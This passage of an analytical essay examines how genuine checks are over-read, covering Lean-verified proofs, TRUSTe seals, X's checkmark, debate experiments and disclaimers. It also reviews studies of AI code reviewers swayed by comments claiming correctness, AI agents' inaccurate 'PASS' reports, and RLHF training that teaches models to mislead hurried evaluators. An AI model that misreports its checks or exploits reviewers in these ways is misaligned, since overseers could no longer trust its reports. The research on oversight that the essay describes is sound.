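A reader who has confirmed that the code compiles can be confident of Corollary 5.4. The rest of the argument for Lech's conjecture still depends on the written proof. If that proof uses the corollary, the formal proof removes one place where it could have failed and makes the conjecture somewhat more likely to be true. The lack of a formal proof of the conjecture itself is only weak evidence against the paper, because formalising a long argument takes work and OpenAI had said that more code would follow.

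theHigherGeometer (2026), a reader of Xena's post, believes that the code attached to the paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same limitation. A reader who relied on a summary would have trouble noticing either case. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, a "Lean" badge marks each family with a formalisation in the repository. The 40 families in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers, so a badge can apply to a family in which one paper has code and another has none. The badge also doesn't distinguish a proof of the main theorem from a proof of a corollary.

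Even the number of papers with Lean code is unclear. Xena gives it as "around 45%" of the 722, or about 325 papers, but 290 is only 40 percent. Both figures could be right if some of the 290 theorems have more than one paper. Earlier counts were lower. *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), from the French news site Actu Alt Plus, reported that 162 manuscripts had their main result checked in Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete certificate at 42 percent, apparently of the 372 problems.

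| Count | Number | As a share of 722 papers | As a share of 372 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus, 8 October: main result checked | 162 | 22% | 44% |
| Leech and colleagues, 10 October: complete certificate | about 156 | 22% | 42% |
| Xena, 12 November: some Lean code | 290 | 40% | 78% |
| The same, without the 38 that omit the main theorem | about 252 | 35% | 68% |

The two October counts nearly agree if both are counts of families. The November figure may be higher because OpenAI had added code by then, because it includes partial formalisations, or both. Someone who hears that 45 percent of the papers have Lean code could conclude that Lean has checked 45 percent of the main theorems. If the 290 are papers, the share Lean has checked is closer to 35 percent.

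According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed on 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people still hadn't checked this for many of the papers, but that there was no reason to expect mismatches. The comparison matters for disproofs as well as proofs, since 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples.

OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence in favour of the formalised papers, because about 60 percent of the papers had no code. A single error shared by three related papers would quite often, by chance, affect only papers without code.

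### Statements that take thousands of lines to read

A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the error in the Fermat example at a glance, but other statements need far more reading. Xena describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Mathlib doesn't yet contain some of the concepts the conjecture uses, so that code has to define them. An error in any of those definitions could change what the Lean statement means without changing the few lines that appear to state the conjecture.

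The classification of finite simple groups poses a similar problem. These groups are the basic components of all finite groups, and the theorem lists every one of them, including 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification. The theorem's statement is part of Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code, and the file containing it imports over 250,000 lines from that library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of most of the sporadic groups.

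Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that they are right. If the code had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and nobody could have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that let in extra groups, because every finite simple group would still appear on the longer list. Reading the 5,600 lines would therefore add something that the proof can't. For the Hodge conjecture, the code contains only the statement, so there is no proof to provide even this partial reassurance.

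When AI systems write statements in bulk, some of the statements are wrong. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who responded. Jack McCarthy examined one book, for which Meta had reported formalising 56 percent of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the successful parts of the algebraic geometry text were exactly those that Mathlib already contained.

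These comments cover only parts of the collection, but they show that 45,000 passes can be weak evidence for a claim about textbooks. Lean had accepted every declaration, and Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

### The written argument beside the Lean proof

A paper's written proof can be wrong even when the formal statement is faithful and its Lean proof passes the check. Readers of a paper with Lean code may be asked to accept the formal statement, the theorem in words and the written argument. The kernel's acceptance establishes the formal statement, and also the theorem in words if the formal statement expresses it faithfully, but it doesn't establish that the written argument is correct.

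Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a school-level example. They asked an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, to turn a written proof into Lean. The theorem was that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and the written proof began by factoring p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Lean's check confirms the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

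The main example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Cook (2026) noted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, the day after the announcement, that OpenAI released a Lean proof in September together with its result that solutions can blow up in finite time. The repository described its contents as Lean formalisations "of the results presented in" the paper. "Results" could mean the main theorem or every numbered lemma, and the description is inaccurate if it means every numbered lemma.

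One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns an operator N that differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and its inverse N⁻¹, which undoes this. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The written paper and the closest Lean theorem then give different bounds:

- written paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of F. The difference comes from how each proof sums over the frequencies of F. Applying N⁻¹ can enlarge the part at frequency k by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Four extra derivatives reduce it by a factor of about (1 + |k|)⁴, leaving terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, whose sum is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof reuses a more general result with terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, so it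 needs a fifth extra derivative.

So the mismatch doesn't expose an error. The short written argument for four derivatives looks sound, given the earlier bound it relies on, and five were evidently enough for the Lean proof. But the Lean theorem is not a check of the stronger bound in the paper.

Another mismatch occurs in a step towards proving that two solutions of the equations must be equal. The paper bounds an integral by the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also includes how steeply that difference varies. The proofs of the two bounds use different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate both mismatches with answers from ChatGPT, and they told it in their prompts that they suspected a problem. But they also reproduce the relevant code, so their case doesn't depend on the chatbot.

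They attribute the mismatches to the way AI systems produce such proofs. A system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so the system can depart from the written argument, and must do so if that argument is wrong.

Neither OpenAI nor anyone else seems to have published a direct reply. A defender of the Lean proof would have little to dispute, because Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem is correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But they go too far in suggesting that the process may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. Suppose a reader gives a written proof a 60 percent chance of being correct, and thinks a flawed proof has an even chance of leading to a true theorem. Learning that the theorem is true rules out half of the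 cases in which the proof is flawed and raises the 60 percent to 75, which is a real gain but far from the certainty the reader can have about the theorem.

News coverage has made the opposite mistake. Reed (2026), writing for El-Balad.com, called the mismatch a "proof error" in the headline. As with the lean-zip headline, people who read only this one would think a proof had failed.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

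Lean's users have also shown how much a formal proof can establish when they examine it properly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) worked through the four questions in Xena's post and certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

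They began with the statement. Alpöge had used the one already in Mathlib, which in ordinary notation reads:

*For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even number, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement long before anyone had a proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how it came to include the condition s ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib has to assign one. When Loeffler first announced a version without the condition, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the assigned value were 0, s = 1 would count as a zero off the critical line and the formal statement would be false. The value turned out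 to be about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference, but it took experts to notice the possible problem.

The next question was whether the code compiled, which can be hard to check for very large proofs. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof file.

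They then had to establish that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a different proposition with the same name. Community members wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's library. According to Andrew Sutherland's log of the checks, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were also identical to the official ones. Otherwise, someone could have kept the wording of the statement but changed the definition of ζ that it uses.

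Finally, they tested the proof with more than one checker, because Lean once had a soundness bug, a fault that could let the kernel accept a proof of something false. Several programs written in different languages accepted the exported proof, and two of them come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Sutherland found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden `sorry`.

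He also reported the pass well in his log, without overstating it. Five of the 175,187 modules exceeded one checker's default step limit and passed only when he raised the limit. Two older checkers stopped because they didn't support a construction in the proof, and he recorded this as "declined" rather than as a rejection. He also listed the unfinished runs.

The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis, but the library also contains proofs of four further theorems, including the corresponding result for functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's checks confirmed these proofs as well. But their statements about L-functions came with the release, so they had not had the years of scrutiny that Mathlib's statement had. Artificial Wasteland examined them clause by clause and found that two would have been false without a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros.

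On 25 November, Luke Sernau released a shorter version of the proof, which has the same statements but uses another version of Mathlib. Sutherland compared the two versions and found that the top-level definitions were the same but some of those beneath them differed. He noted that nobody had formally checked that the two were equivalent. He had also built and checked the shorter proof, so the caveat is only about whether the same words mean exactly the same thing in both.

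To trust the result, a reader needs to study about twenty lines of statements and the list of axioms, while computers check the other 17 million lines. That is far less reading than the classification of finite simple groups requires, because Mathlib already contained the definitions and experts had checked them. The difficulty of reviewing a statement therefore depends little on the size of its proof.

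### Whether believing a certificate is an appeal to authority

Most people who accept the Riemann proof won't run a checker or study Mathlib's definition of ζ. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

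Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until forced to accept it. With Lean, the software does the sceptic's job. But Friedman thinks people also learn mathematics by being sceptical themselves. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third crossing soon sees why there can't be one. A Lean certificate for the same fact wouldn't give the reader that picture.

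This fairly describes what most readers do, though the authority here is unusually easy to test. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions, and one independent checker can check it in under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Someone who runs it no longer has to take other people's word that the checker accepted the proof, but still relies on the checker, the hardware and the experts who examined the definitions. Mathematicians relied on experts long before Lean. Few of those who cite the classification of finite simple groups have read its original proof, which runs to thousands of pages.

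Friedman's objection is stronger when it concerns understanding. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected its ideas to help with other problems, and nobody can learn those ideas from a list of checkers that accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities did not claim to have explained the ideas, and wrote that they looked forward to work that would.

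## Deliberate use of passed checks to win approval, with human and AI reviewers

The mathematicians who certified the Riemann proof wanted readers to know exactly what they had checked, and Sutherland even listed the runs that hadn't finished. An author who mainly wants approval has less reason to be so careful. Without faking a result, such an author can use a genuine pass to win approval for claims the check didn't cover.

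### Three choices open to an author

An author decides which claims to submit to a check, where to put the result, and how to word the sentence that connects it to the rest of the report. If the author picked the claims, eight passes can justify much less confidence in the rest of the report, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Placement matters because readers blend checked and unchecked material, as Hodge's investors did with the audited accounts and the letter.

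Wording matters most when few readers will look at what the check tested. In the migration report, the name `merge_preserves_data` makes a lemma about customer numbers sound as if it covers all the data. Karazoupis (2026) showed in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a deliberately misleading formal statement of a famous conjecture could pass every kernel check he ran.

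Placement and wording, like the choice of claims, can be innocent. Authors put results first because reviewers are busy, and summarise formal statements because most people can't read them. A reviewer who has only the report usually can't tell whether the author was careless or calculating. Some of the best evidence about the pattern therefore comes from websites and online platforms, where outsiders could compare the mark with what was behind it.

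### Why untrustworthy websites bought trust seals

In the 2000s a website could pay an organisation called TRUSTe to certify its privacy practices, then display the seal on the page where visitors entered their details. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's membership list with data on about half a million popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a new email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs the site offered to check them for spyware.

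Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 percent of uncertified sites. Edelman repeated the finding in a journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

In Edelman's data, 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

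Economists call this adverse selection, where an offer attracts the people whom the other side would least like to deal with. Suppose a seal with a lax review costs $5,000 a year and brings in 1,000 extra registrations. An honest shop that earns $4 from each registration would lose $1,000 by buying the seal, while a site that earns $8 because it also sells the email addresses to spammers would gain $3,000. A strict review would change that, because the second site would have to stop selling addresses to spammers to pass.

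TRUSTe's review was not strict in this sense. It relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices, and its rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or forbid bundled spyware. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year, so it lost money whenever it turned one away. It counted 3,416 complaints received since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

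One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partner offers. Its privacy policy allowed it to share their email addresses, and a single test address then received 485 different emails a week. The site may have been following its policy exactly. A visitor who took the seal to mean that the site was safe to sign up with would have mistaken a check of its privacy disclosures for approval of the whole business.

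If visitors learned that the seal meant so little, they would ignore it and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that it survived because some visitors never learn and others learn slowly, judging current members by earlier ones. TRUSTe's history fits slow learning. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4 percent is higher because it covers only members among the popular sites.) Edelman had no records of sites' past behavior, so he assumed that earlier members had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

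TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a programme can improve every applicant and still have members that are worse than the average site if the sites that apply are worse to begin with.

A better objection is that sites seeking a privacy seal tend to collect personal data, which gives them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the link between certification and untrustworthiness was about half as strong but still statistically significant. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

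BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required membership of a local branch and a satisfactory record on complaints, and only three of its 287 certified sites (1 percent) were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the advantage could be due to chance, and in Edelman's analysis of sites with forms or downloads, the seal's estimated effect was negative but not statistically significant. The stricter requirements also left BBBOnLine with a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones.

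### The EU's fine over X's blue checkmark

Twitter once put a blue checkmark beside accounts it had verified, so that someone looking for an actor could tell the real account from others with the same name. After Twitter became X, anyone could get the checkmark by paying for a subscription. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, an article for the European consumer group BEUC, point out that X changed what the checkmark meant without changing how it looked. Users who had learned the old meaning had no visual cue that it no longer applied.

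The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first decision finding a breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the three breaches behind the fine. The Commission found that X's checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams, including impersonation. The other two breaches concerned X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data.

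In a statement reprinted by EU Reporter, the Commission explained that the law doesn't require platforms to verify users but does forbid them from falsely claiming to have done so. X's badge reliably showed that an account had paid, and the Commission didn't object to X selling it. By the Commission's reasoning, X deceived users by attaching the word "verified" and a familiar mark to that payment.

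The Commission's finding was also narrower than some summaries of it. It found that X sold the status without "meaningfully verifying" who was behind an account, whereas *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) says "without any verification".

X is contesting the decision. X, Elon Musk and a related company brought three cases on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X still proposed changes to the checkmark in March, and by July it had relabelled the accounts from "verified" to "premium", according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

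The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access, and doesn't mention the checkmark. The Commission's acceptance of the plan is therefore no evidence that it considers the checkmark problem solved, although a reader could easily conclude from the headline that it had approved the new label.

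Later in July, Samyn and Rossetti were still warning that the badge confused people. They want X to make its meaning clearer and change how the algorithm treats accounts that have it. Google had replaced its misunderstood padlock icon, whereas X kept the badge's picture and changed the word. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, arguing that the Commission had exceeded its authority. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that it was ready to defend the fine. The EU's General Court had not yet ruled at that point.

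### Verified quotations in debates

The seal and the checkmark misled people who rarely looked further. Judges in debate experiments tried hard to find the truth but could see only what the debaters showed them. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a less informed judge picks one. AI researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

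In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated difficult questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters and a tool that marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the story.

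The tool checked only that the quoted words appeared in the text. It didn't check who spoke them, whether the speaker was lying, or whether the words supported the debater's answer. Suppose the question is who sabotaged a ship, and a debater quotes the captain saying "I cut the fuel line myself". The quotation would pass the check, but the reader learns on the next page that the captain was covering for a cadet. A judge who can't read the story could trust the quotation and wrongly conclude that the captain was the saboteur.

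In a debate, an opponent can quote the passages that the other side left out. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, a format in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. Judges were correct 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. The adviser could also quote from the story, so the gap comes more from having an opponent than from having verified quotations.

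In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debates with verified quotations raised human judges' accuracy to 88 percent, from 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. AI judges' accuracy rose from 48 to 76 percent. Human judges still chose the wrong answer in 12 percent of cases and AI judges in 24 percent, but these results don't show how many of those errors came from genuine quotations used misleadingly.

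Later work suggested that debate's advantage depends more on the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task tested. Compared with letting the judge answer directly, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on other tasks.

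A reviewer of the migration report is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy, except that the reviewer can open the code. The agent alone decides which genuine results to show, and nobody is assigned to point out that the test database holds only 600 customers.

### AI reviewers and claims of correctness

Companies increasingly use AI systems to review code, and these systems also read any text that comes with it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that text could change the systems' verdicts. They collected 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They removed all existing comments from the solutions, then asked AI models to judge each one with and without a short added comment declaring it correct.

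The table shows their results averaged over C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. The last column is calculated for equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, as in the experiment.

| AI reviewer | Correct code accepted | Incorrect code rejected | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86%, or 93% with the comment | 60%, or 49% with the comment | 73%, or 71% with the comment |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79%, or 88% | 66%, or 56% | 73%, or 72% |
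| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65%, or 82% | 79%, or 63% | 72%, or 72% |

The comment made all three models accept more wrong solutions but also more correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. These effects balanced because half of the code was correct. If nine solutions in ten were wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall accuracy would fall from 78 to 65 percent. The leniency helps an author who knows their code is bad, without any benefit to the reviewer.

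Comments implying that an expert had written the code had much smaller effects, and almost none on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models to write test cases before judging didn't remove the biases. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that AI judges were similarly sensitive to changes in their instructions when the code stayed the same. Cues that favoured one of two candidates made judges more accurate if that candidate was better and less accurate if it wasn't.

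Claims that code is free of bugs can also lead reviewers to miss security faults. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave four models real files with known vulnerabilities and varied how the request described the code. Describing it as bug-free reduced the rate at which models detected vulnerabilities by 16 to 93 percent, depending on the model and the wording. The paper's introduction gives the same range in percentage points, which would be a larger drop. False alarms changed much less than missed vulnerabilities.

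In that experiment the reassurance was part of the reviewer's own instructions, which an outside author doesn't normally write. Trusting the person who gives the instructions is a somewhat different mistake from trusting the author of the code. Mitropoulos and colleagues therefore ran another study in which the misleading description accompanied the proposed change, as an author's description would. Some AI reviewers then approved changes that brought back old vulnerabilities. Hiding the descriptions and telling the reviewers to ignore them restored detection in all the cases with an interactive assistant and 94 percent of those with an autonomous reviewer. This doesn't show that hiding text would undo the 16 to 93 percent drop, which came from the other experiment.

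All of these are claims of correctness, not passed checks. Anyone can write that code is correct, so a good reviewer should ignore the claim, which carries almost no information compared with a genuine test result. These studies therefore show that AI reviewers can give weight to unsupported claims, but they don't show how much those reviewers overestimate what a real passed check covers.

The little direct evidence suggests otherwise. In the study of AI reviewers mentioned earlier, telling two models that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their judgments. Models may treat a specific statement about tests differently from a general assurance, or the effect may have been too small to detect. Moon's and Mitropoulos's experiments also used models from 2024 and early 2025. The developers have since released much stronger models, so the percentages from these experiments are a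 poor guide to how often a current AI reviewer would make these mistakes.

### AI agents' reports of their own checks

A reviewer who reads "all 212 tests pass" often has only the agent's report as evidence that the tests ran. Two small studies from 2026 compared agents' reports with the code.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, examined a platform where a coordinating agent announces that it has fixed faults, often with the word "PASS". They checked the code for ten of these announcements and could not confirm four of the fixes in the files where the agent said they were. They conclude that nobody should rely on such announcements without an independent check.

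That advice is sensible, but the 40 percent failure rate is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Their own breakdown shows that the relevant code existed in all four cases. In two, it was in a different file from the one announced. In another, it was in a folder that their search didn't cover. In the fourth, it was in the named file, and they couldn't reproduce their own verdict that it was missing.

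Lei and Lei also ran the platform, did the checking, and disclosed that one of them operated the announcing agent. It's therefore unclear how much can be learned from the results about what AI systems write unprompted. They checked only that code was present and never ran it, so even the six confirmed fixes might not work.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) offers more data, though from a single project. Claude models wrote all of a 21,000-line program, including its tests, over 25 sessions with one user. Leith checked the factual claims Claude made to the user during this work. They were accurate 94.3 percent of the time when Claude was reporting or verifying a fact, 91.1 percent when explaining how existing code worked, and 89.3 percent when diagnosing the cause of a problem, but only 79.4 percent when proposing a change to the design.

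About one in every four or five responses contained at least one inaccuracy. This is consistent with the high accuracy of individual claims, because a response can make several claims. If a response makes four claims and each independently has a 94.3 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 21 percent.

The differences between kinds of claim matter more to a reader of agents' reports than the overall rate does. Someone who checks a few of an agent's factual reports and finds them right might also trust its proposed designs, which in this project were wrong more than three times as often. The study doesn't report separately how reliable statements such as "the tests pass" are.

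Neither study provides evidence of deception. An agent that names the wrong file has made a mistake that helps nobody, and Leith's percentages don't indicate that Claude's errors made its work look better than it was.

### Whether models learn to exploit reviewers

The clearest evidence that training can teach models to mislead reviewers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. In the study, people who had only a few minutes per answer judged the model's work on reading questions and programming problems, both before and after this training.

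Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but training made them better at convincing the evaluators without making them better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some of the trained model's programs were wrong but passed every test the evaluators tried, and they were also harder to read.

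This is close to the deliberate use of passed checks, except that the evaluators chose the tests. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write code that passes a hurried reviewer's checks, but it doesn't show a model choosing which of its own claims to check, or placing a genuine pass beside a claim it has judged to be weak.

Models could plausibly learn to use passed checks to win approval, but this is still a conjecture. If reviewers approve reports more readily when they begin with a list of passed checks, training on those approvals will reward such reports whether or not the checks cover the important claims. The model wouldn't need to plan this or understand why the reports succeed. But the same training could discourage the habit if reviewers marked reports down for leaving out obvious checks.

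Training against an opponent seems to matter a good deal. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to persuade an AI judge. When the models trained against an opponent, the judge became more accurate as they got better at winning. They found no such benefit when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, which is how an agent usually files a report.

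## Ways to keep a check's meaning within its scope

When no opponent is there to object, something else has to stop readers from taking a pass to mean more than it established. Regulators, auditors and toolmakers have tried adding warnings, placing duties on whoever displays the mark, and changing how authors report and record their checks.

### Disclaimers on food supplements

Makers of food supplements in the United States may claim that a product supports a normal function of the body, such as heart health, without government review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which does review medicines, requires a notice on the label when they make such a claim. FDA's *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) quotes the notice, which begins "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and adds that the product is not meant to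 treat or prevent any disease. The notice is there to keep shoppers from assuming that the FDA's review of medicines also covers the supplement.

Shoppers seem to get little from the notice. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarises a review of 11 studies published in *Health Affairs*. People either overlooked the notice or said it didn't change their view, and randomised tests found little difference between products with and without it. Many still believed the FDA had evaluated a product after seeing a notice saying it hadn't. According to the trade publication MM&M, many dismissed the notice as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", which is understandable because it appears on every such product.

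Many people wrongly believe that a government agency must approve products such as herbal supplements for effectiveness before anyone can sell them. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8 percent of supplement users and 45 percent of non-users believed this.

When shoppers do read a label's claims, they infer more than the claims state. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, invented a supplement called Viadin H and showed 2,164 American adults one of four labels. About 40 percent of those who saw a label about the heart thought the supplement would probably lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with about 20 percent of those who saw a label about the brain, although neither kind of label mentioned a disease.

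In a second survey, about fish oil, one label had "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" on the front and a caveat about inconclusive research in smaller type on the back. Of the people who saw it, 60.3 percent thought the product would probably lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 53.9 percent for a label with no claim and 62.5 percent for "supports heart health". Because the front claims differed, the survey can't isolate the effect of the caveat, but the caveat clearly didn't cancel the effect of the claim.

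Rewording a caveat can make misreadings worse. In an FDA experiment, one set of caveats about the strength of the evidence raised people's ratings of the evidence for the two highest grades of supplement claim. *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* reports that most American consumers take such caveats as a comment on product quality. People can also misremember accurate wording. Holly Ober of UCLA describes research in which people frequently recalled "clinically studied" as "clinically proven".

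*Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists’ Responsibility in Professional Practice* cites a study in which weight-loss supplements with the FDA notice carried 7.4 claims on average, compared with 5.5 for those without it. The law requires the notice only on products with certain claims, so one would expect a difference even if makers weren't using the notice as cover for extra claims.

Notices are inexpensive but take up space. In its December 2025 letter, the FDA stopped enforcing a rule that the notice appear on every panel with a relevant claim, citing label clutter and unnecessary cost. It still requires a link, such as an asterisk, from each claim to the notice.

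A note at the foot of the migration report saying "some claims have not been verified" would probably work no better than the supplement notice. The "AUDITED" and "NOT AUDITED" labels in Hodge's experiment did reduce confusion, perhaps because they marked the status of the material people were reading.

### Duties on whoever displays a mark

A regulator can instead make the seller responsible for what a mark leads people to believe. The US Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides explain how the agency applies the law on deceptive marketing to environmental claims. Under the 2012 edition, a seal that doesn't make clear what it was awarded for is likely to suggest that a product is good for the environment overall, which sellers can hardly ever substantiate. Sellers should not use such a seal unless clear and prominent wording limits it to specific benefits. A certificate from an independent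 body doesn't relieve them of this duty.

This rule deals with claims that stretch a pass to properties the check didn't cover. A company that has tested its packaging for recycled content can't put a green leaf on the box and leave shoppers to conclude that the detergent inside is harmless to rivers. But the Guides allow for seals with too many criteria to print. In one example, a certifier has evaluated 35 attributes of a window cleaner, and the seller may refer shoppers to a website for the details. Shoppers who don't turn over a cereal packet are unlikely to visit the website. The Guides are also only the agency's interpretation of the law, so to act against a seller it still has to show that the marketing was deceptive.

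When auditors check a company's accounts, International Standard on Auditing 720 also requires them to read the rest of the annual report, including any letter from management, and consider whether it materially contradicts the accounts or what they learned during the audit. The auditor's report must then identify this other information and state that the audit opinion doesn't cover it.

ISA 720 requires the auditor's report to state what the audit covers, and the auditor may also catch a false claim outside that scope. If a letter in the annual report describes rising sales and the accounts show falling ones, the auditor has to act. But a forecast that next year will be the company's best contradicts nothing in the accounts, so investors have to judge it alone. Many of them will never see the statement of what the audit covers, because it is in the auditor's report and not beside the letter.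 Those who do may read too much into it, since an auditor who reports having "nothing to report" on the letter has only found no contradictions and has not verified the rest of it.

The same duty would be useful in software. Whoever runs the migration's tests could read the agent's claims and object that results from 600 test customers don't support "no data is lost." This would take an engineer a few minutes, but it works only if the engineer notices that the claim goes beyond the tests.

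### A status for every claim

Google removed its misunderstood lock icon, and researchers helped AI reviewers find security faults by hiding authors' claims of correctness. But the reviewer of the migration needs to see both the passes and the claims, so the report has to show how they relate. A table can do this, with one row for each claim, including the broad ones, and columns for the check, its scope and the result. If no check covered a claim, the result is "not checked".

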